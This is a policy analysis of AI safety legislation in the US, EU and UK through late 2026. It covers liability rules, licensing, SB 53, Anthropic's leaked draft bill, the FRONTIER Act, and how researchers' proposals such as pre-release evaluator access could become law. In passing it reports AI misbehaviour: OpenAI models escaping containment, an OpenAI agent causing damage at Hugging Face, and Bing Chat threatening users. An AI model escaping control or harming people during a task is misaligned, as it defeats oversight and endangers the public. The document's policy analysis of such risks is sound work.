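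The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, dropped strict liability. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. Legislators set the proposal aside while they finished the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. Consumer groups and Parliament's lead negotiator, Axel Voss, had wanted to keep it.

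Cost was probably the main obstacle, since the directive was meant to make it easier to win damages from companies. Technology trade associations opposed it, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation to make European business more competitive. American pressure may also have contributed. Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules in Paris the same week, but that timing is the only evidence of a link, and it is grade 4 evidence.

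Opponents also had a fair argument that the directive duplicated other law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault, and has its own rules on disclosing evidence. Some of what the experts wanted became law anyway. But the revised directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does little for a job applicant rejected by a biased system.

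### Licensing of frontier developers

Licensing of AI developers did not advance in the US Senate, although it had powerful backers in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for it at a hearing in May. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework under which an independent body would license developers of "sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing at a hearing a few days later. The framework never became a bill, and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's working group did not propose licensing in the plan for AI legislation it published in May 2024.

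The framework was too vague to enforce as written. It did not define "sophisticated" or specify how safe a model had to be for its developer to get a license. A compute threshold could have settled who needed a license, but there was no agreed test for granting one. It is hard to know whether this vagueness stopped the proposal, because the senators never turned the outline into legislative text. But it did make the plan easier to attack, since smaller companies and open-source developers could assume they would need licenses too.

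Some critics objected to any central regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such a body would invite regulatory capture by several interest groups. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies have jobs or income to protect from AI and could press the regulator to restrict it. The paper concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, which weakens the common suspicion that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licensing for that reason.

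By 2025 the main argument against licensing was competition with China. That May, Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, although he had asked another Senate committee for something very similar two years earlier. Fear of falling behind also helped to weaken the EU's rules for general-purpose models in 2023. China's algorithm registry already works somewhat like a license for generative models, which makes the competition argument less persuasive.

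### SB 1047 and disagreement about the risk

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 even though it had the detail that the Senate framework lacked. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had urged him to do so in a 2024 letter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the letter, in which they wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also warned of unintended consequences for US competitiveness, so even this veto cannot be attributed to a single cause.

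Newsom's veto message likewise asked for rules "rooted in science and fact". He signed SB 53's disclosure rules a year later despite doubt about the risk, so that doubt probably mattered more for the vetoed bill, which could have kept a model off the market.

### How companies influence the debate

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in US policy on general-purpose AI. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. The table shows how many experts named each channel of industry influence.

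| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers show which channels the experts thought of, not how much influence each channel has. Agenda-setting, the most common answer, is also among the hardest to trace in a legal text. The remedies Wei and colleagues recommend include building technical expertise in government and civil society and finding independent funding for AI research.

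Some independent evidence supports the worry about academics. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also cite earlier research finding that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Such ties can influence which questions researchers ask, even if they answer them honestly.

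*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of capture in documented events. The most common kinds were influencing public debate and knowledge, and evading laws on matters such as privacy and copyright or interpreting them contentiously. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating. These closely match the objections to the liability directive and to licensing. But the paper uses a broad idea of capture, and a company that argues publicly against a costly rule may be right.

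### Election spending in 2026

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent money on the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator.

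On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the effort. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described the donation as a way to counter Leading the Future, according to the Chinese news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (凤凰网, 2026).

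These figures are early pledges and do not show what each side spent in total. It is also hard to tell whether the money changed any vote on an AI bill, because a legislator who drops a proposal for fear of attack ads has no reason to admit it. Safety groups benefit from having a rich ally, but this means that much of the money on both sides now comes from the industry that the laws would regulate.

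### Preemption as the price of a federal law

Preemption can undo a safety law after it has passed. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among the laws that would be overridden. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a word the draft did not distinguish from preemption.

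Safety advocates would have gained a lot in return. Large developers would have had to publish frontier AI frameworks, submit to audits by licensed organizations, and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. LawAI notes that the draft also authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, and gave it a partly regulatory role. No state could create a national regulator.

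Still, few people liked the bargain. Carson, who also runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum protection in state law into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that it addressed loss of control but thought it was too weak to justify overriding the states. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper's *US Federal*). On the right, Representative Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

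The three-year limit may have come from outside Congress. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a complete draft statute, had combined transparency duties for frontier developers with a three-year "national learning period" for the states. The match is grade 3 but weak, because three years is an obvious compromise after the Senate rejected ten.

### Anthropic's draft bill

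Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill based on their draft, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised within days to revise part of it.

Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

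Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the harm thresholds in Anthropic's bill by pointing out that they came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and describe, while Anthropic's bill uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for disclosure rules may be far too high for deciding when officials can act.

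Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). Anthropic published the framework in June 2026, so readers can check this claim by comparing the two documents.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate models | Government publishes standards and explores licensing | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
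| Who pays evaluators | Government or a pooled industry fund | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including direct orders from an agency or a lawsuit | Commerce must persuade a court, which owes it no deference |
| Preemption | Only for a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and then narrowly | Covers state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
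| Updating the rules | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may write further rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

On every point compared, the bill is either easier on developers than the framework or takes the framework's most lenient option. It also matters who pays the evaluators. The framework warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator, and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators at random. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill required evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but an evaluator that wants repeat business has an incentive to find fewer such risks.

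*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the bill would require the court to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the bill did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim also found that parts of the bill improved on the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security, failed containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

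Anthropic had some good reasons to write a bill. Congressional offices had asked to see its ideas in legal language, and few outsiders know as much about how developers test models. It could also reasonably want a judge involved after its recent experience of unchecked executive power. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the White House had used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Mythos and Fable 5 models, and the company shut out all users to avoid breaking the order. Cimino added that some members of Congress will not support a safety law unless it limits regulation somewhere.

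The objection to a company drafting its own regulation is that it has an interest in the limits it writes for its regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes more generally how policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the bill could become the starting point for negotiations. He thought officials should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue in court afterward, especially since an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of inside information. Anthropic's reputation for caution adds to the danger, because a legislator could defend a weak clause by saying that the safety-minded company had proposed it.

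In a post on December 7, Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes. He said his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text himself (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). He also acknowledged that the preemption clause was too broad. He contrasted the episode with SB 1047, for which he had written several alternative structures himself, discussed them with the bill's sponsors and drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. He believed at the time that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral. Senator Wiener accepted many of the changes, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

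Anthropic's bill shows how regulatory capture could happen without anyone noticing, though it cannot be a case of capture itself because nobody has enacted it. Critics could compare the bill with the framework only because someone leaked the bill. Without the leak, the first public version might have carried a legislator's name.

### How much evidence does a rule need?

The argument that nobody had shown the harm helped defeat SB 1047, and some scholars have made a similar one. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", meaning rules that are costly or hard to reverse, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. Bommasani and a larger group developed the argument in *Science* in 2025. They wanted policy to produce evidence as well as follow it, through testing,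 disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers, as the California report also recommended.

The case for this approach is that a badly aimed rule can do harm and use up political support for a better one. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods. Bommasani thinks AI also needs a way for experts to establish what they agree on, modeled on the UN's climate panel, which reports disagreement in standardized terms instead of forcing a consensus. He concedes that governments often make important policy without consulting scientists and that evidence can come slowly, but he would respond by gathering evidence faster.

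In their reply to the 2024 article, Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive statements than about its subtler biases. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

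Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research. They print three unattributed quotations, from a doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, a climate skeptic in 1990 and the Lofgren letter of 2024, and ask the reader to guess which is which. The exercise is effective, but it proves only that the arguments sound alike. Regulators eventually had strong evidence against tobacco, while the evidence on AI catastrophes is still mostly indirect.

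They also found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. One was Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the AI company World Labs and helped lead Newsom's working group. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The article should have disclosed these ties, but the omission does not make its argument wrong.

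The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both think officials know too little about AI and want governments to require or encourage disclosure and testing to inform them. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind and find that none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, including the EU, China and the United States, has done all it could. Bommasani also accepts their concern about industry's influence on AI research, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage that influence. California's SB 53 is roughly the law that both sides' arguments support.

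The 2024 article and Casper and colleagues disagree about who should have to provide evidence when a risk is uncertain. The article would require advocates of a strict rule to prove the danger first. Casper and colleagues reply that companies hold much of the proof, so demanding evidence is unfair unless the law also makes companies produce it. This is a strong argument for audits and incident reports but a weaker one for licensing, because a government that makes developers hand over their test results still has to decide which results are bad enough to keep a model off the market.

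## How could a safety researcher's proposal reach law now?

A safety researcher's proposal probably has the best chance of becoming law if it is a narrow duty, already worded, that legislators can add to a text they are still drafting. As of December 2026, no AI safety bill is close to passing the US Congress, but three House members are asking experts for help with one, and the EU is due to review its Code of Practice by 2027.

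### Five conditions

Proposals that became binding rules tended to meet five conditions. The conditions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes are already known, so they are rules of thumb at best.

Legislators need a threshold they can measure, such as the 10^26 operations that SB 53 took from Biden's executive order. The 2023 Senate plan to license "sophisticated" models had no such threshold and never became a bill. But a measurable threshold is not enough, because SB 1047 used the same one and Newsom vetoed it.

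A proposal also has a better chance if it makes an existing practice compulsory. SB 53 did this with companies' safety frameworks, but it left out their promise in Seoul to hold back models that were too risky. Holding back a model is a bigger sacrifice than publishing a document, because the company can lose its lead. Government testing may be the next practice to be required. Senator Josh Hawley, who has a bill to require it, said in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some of this "informally" and that he wanted to "firm it up" (Mollenkamp and Behrmann, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). However, the practice is still obscure enough that senators asked in August how the voluntary reviews worked (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*, 2026).

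Draft text has to be ready when lawmakers have an opportunity to use it. Wiener's office could expand SB 53 within weeks of the California report because SB 1047 had already covered most of the same ground. Clarke and colleagues' 2021 warning about general-purpose AI came without replacement wording and had no visible effect on the Council's next draft. Opportunities in 2026 have been short. House members introduced a "kill switch" bill a few days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A month later, another House member wanted to add containment rules to a bill already in Congress, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A researcher with a tested containment clause could have sent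 it to either office immediately.

Dean Ball had a complete draft statute ready in 2025. It left states free to regulate how people use AI but not how developers build it, and the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 made the same distinction. The similarity is weak grade 3 evidence that Ball influenced their draft, because the distinction is common.

The decision-maker also has to trust whoever convenes the experts. Newsom chose the leaders of the California working group himself and signed a bill based on their report. In Brazil, the president of the Senate chose the jurists, but the Chamber of Deputies had no part in the choice and still has not voted on their bill.

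Finally, an institution has to be able to enforce the rule. The EU's AI Office asked developers about outside evaluation a year after the Code of Practice appeared. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had no regulator to enforce it and never bound a private employer.

SB 1047 met most of these conditions but lacked the backing of experts the governor had chosen. SB 53 had that backing and also dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more. Modest proposals are also more likely to meet the conditions, so a researcher who meets all five may end up with a law that requires little more of companies than they already do.

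### An example: access for evaluators before release

Suppose a researcher wants developers to let independent evaluators test a model before its release. SB 53 only makes developers describe how they use outside evaluators, and the EU's requirement is in a voluntary code. The table gives one possible binding US rule and the research each part would need.

| Part of the rule | Possible wording | What research has to supply |
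|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any developer of a model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train, including later modifications | Yearly estimates of how many models this covers and which dangerous ones it misses |
| Trigger | 45 days before the model goes to customers or into general use inside the company | Data on how long a competent evaluation takes |
| Access | The version planned for release, a version without safeguards, and the developer's own test results | Experiments on what evaluators miss with less access |
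| Accreditation and payment | The federal testing center, CAISI, accredits and assigns evaluators; developers pay into a common fund | Trials of evaluators on models with a known hidden ability; the cost of an evaluation |
| Bad result | The developer delays release for up to 30 days while it fixes the problem and evaluators test again; the Commerce Department can extend the delay | Pass marks set in advance, with error rates |
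| Penalty | No release without access, and daily fines for breaking this rule | Estimates of what an early release is worth to a company |
| Updates | CAISI can raise or lower the threshold after a yearly public review | Trends in what models can do with a given amount of compute |

The closest proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Obernolte-Trahan draft. It starts from the same 10^26 operations but adds tests of company size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A large developer needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The auditor must show basic competence but does not need a license, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

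Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. The rule in the table has no size test, because a company that has spent $9 billion can also build a dangerous model. But more companies would then need evaluators, who are already scarce.

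The trigger includes use inside the company because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face. Covering internal use would not have prevented that damage, since testing a model requires running it, but it would stop a company from using an unexamined model on its own work for months.

The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers see unredacted records and assessments at any time. The Trahan office's summary does not specify which versions of the model they could test, and an evaluator who only reads the developer's results is unlikely to find what the developer missed. To help settle how much access the law should require, researchers could give the same evaluators increasing access to one model and count the dangerous abilities they find at each stage. If removing the safeguards reveals nothing new, the law need not require it, but if it reveals many more abilities,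 a company would have trouble dismissing a request for that access as speculative.

Advocates of testing disagree about who should do it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private verifiers. It says that good enough tests do not exist yet, that groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that a licensed profession would attract money and talent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group led by Brad Carson, also points to the lack of a private market but concludes that the government should do the testing first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms.

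The case for starting with government assessments is stronger because there are so few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and says a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. However, it warns about a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would be more likely to miss it. In the example, the 45 days should therefore start only when evaluators have full access, so that a developer can't use up the time by delaying access.

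Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own verifier, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Anthropic suggested a common fund and assigned evaluators in its June framework, and these would address any lack of independence sooner.

The hardest part is deciding what happens after a bad result. FRONTIER's verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which no existing test can measure. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then provisionally suspend the model for 45 days, or suspend it for 90 days after a written finding, and could renew the suspension only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick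 hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This emergency power would not cover a model that failed the verifier's assessment without posing an imminent risk. The 30-day delay in the example is meant for such cases.

Any power to stop a release will meet resistance, so a researcher could prepare a second version of the proposal in which evaluators only report their results to CAISI and publish a summary. This version is much weaker, but it would show how often models fail, which legislators would want to know before giving anyone the power to block a release.

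Fines alone may not secure access for evaluators. FRONTIER's maximum is $1 million a day for each violation of the verification rules, so a company that shut evaluators out for 45 days could owe $45 million for a single violation. That is less than half a percent of the $10 billion a developer must have spent to count as very large. Beating a rival to market may be worth more than the fine, which is why the example makes access a condition of release. FRONTIER's penalties for defying an emergency order are ten times higher, and willful violations are crimes.

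FRONTIER would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Without one, officials would have to ask Congress to lower the thresholds if cheaper training methods put dangerous abilities into smaller models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, by contrast, would never let safety standards fall below a level already set, though the whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Allowing changes in both directions seems more sensible, provided the agency has to publish its reasons.

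### Openings in December 2026

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors took seven weeks to cut the June draft to its safety provisions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They also narrowed its preemption of state law. The bill would still stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk, which the California, New York and Illinois laws address.

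Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors then have to start again. If the FRONTIER Act lapses and Obernolte and Trahan reintroduce it, researchers will have another chance to change its wording.

Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the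 election. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* summarizes a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with Anthropic held up the deal. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a stricter bill, which would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, but other senators did not expect the bill to advance.

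The most useful opening for a researcher is probably the SAFE AI Act, because its sponsors have not finished writing it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, provide emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and let states adopt stronger rules. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer says the sponsors are seeking input on the text "from experts and safety leaders". Maloy, a Republican, wants "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The evaluator-access rule would fit in this bill, which has sponsors from both parties.

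The Future of Life Institute published a model bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on December 4. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones. The text is ready, but the institute still needs a member of Congress to introduce it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that goes much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal AI department. It has not become law. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Researchers could help define what counts as self-improvement, a difficult task because AI already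 writes much of the leading companies' code.

Any federal bill would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. In September Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-regulate". Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, reports that Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. The November elections may change the balance in Congress, but Trump will keep the veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to favor light regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A law on disclosure and outside testing could fit both predictions.

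On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Evaluator access fits under independent checks, and Britain's AI Security Institute could advise on it. However, the compact may not be legally binding. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before any bill.

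### Choosing a route

| Route | Speed | Durability | Cost to the researcher | Openness to technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Years; none yet on frontier safety | High | High, with many offices to persuade | Moderate |
| State statute | SB 53 took less than a year | High, unless Congress preempts it | Moderate with an experienced sponsor | Moderate |
| Executive order | Months | Low; Biden's lasted less than 15 months | Low for people with White House contacts | High, but only for those who see the draft |
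| Public comment | Weeks to write | That of the rule it changes | Low | High for a narrow clarification |
| EU Code of Practice | About ten months | Moderate, because companies can refuse to sign | High for chairs, low for other participants | Very high |
| European technical standards | Years | High | High; the work is unpaid | Very high |
| Government fellowship | About a year before starting | That of the text the fellow works on | A year or more of a career | High |

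Researchers working on evaluator access would probably do best to spend time in 2027 on the SAFE AI Act and the review of the EU's Code. Work on either can help the other. For example, if companies that sign the Code get used to outside evaluation, an American legislator can present a bill requiring it as a record of what companies already do, as Wiener did with safety frameworks. An executive order could come sooner but would be easier to undo.

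### Advocates and honest brokers

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studied disputes over climate research, described four roles for experts in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves policy to others. A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy and so tries to narrow the choice. An honest broker sets out a range of options and lets officials decide. In the evaluator example, an advocate would push for the version with a 30-day delay, while an honest broker would present both that version and the reporting-only one and explain what each would cost and miss.

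Pielke thought advocacy had a proper place in a democracy. He objected mainly to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if the science required it. He also thought honest brokering usually required a committee with varied views, because one person can rarely represent every option fairly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organized a September 16 letter to the Senate that openly advocates binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Twenty organizations signed it, including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, and the Institute for Family Studies, as did individuals such as the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexander Turner.

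In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) come closer to honest brokering. Their tool scores AI policies on how much they emphasize five goals, including safety, civil rights and competition, without endorsing any of them. They acknowledge that policy analysis can't be neutral, because someone has to choose and weigh the goals, and they publish their choices so that users can disagree. The scores don't measure whether a bill that emphasizes safety would make anyone safer.

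The best argument for campaigning is that legislators often act when they are alarmed. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill was motivated largely by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. The talks stalled, but few technical papers have probably prompted three senators to start writing a bill. Companies will lobby whether or not researchers do. If experts who understand a danger only list options, officials may not realize how worried those experts are.

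Campaigning can reduce trust in researchers, although the evidence is mixed. In a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, American adults read statements by a fictional climate scientist. Most kinds of advocacy did not damage the scientist's credibility, but a call for more nuclear power plants did. Floyd Zhang found a clearer effect in 2023. Trump supporters who learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden trusted the journal less and were less willing to read its articles on COVID-19. Together the experiments suggest that endorsing a candidate puts trust at greater risk than endorsing a policy, and that the risk varies by policy. Neither experiment concerned AI or tested how legislators react.

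Partisan labels are harder to avoid. Researchers with links to effective altruism may get one whatever they write, and RAND's non-ideological reputation did not protect it. Working openly with allies from both parties may therefore protect researchers better than staying neutral.

Researchers can also choose a role that suits the work they want to do. Those who want to serve on an expert commission or chair a working group on a code have good reason to avoid campaigns, because officials of both parties have to accept them. Someone whose main contribution is a public warning loses less by taking sides. Evaluators have a conflict of interest, since a law requiring outside testing would bring them work. They are the best source of evidence on how much access a test needs, but someone else should argue for requiring it.
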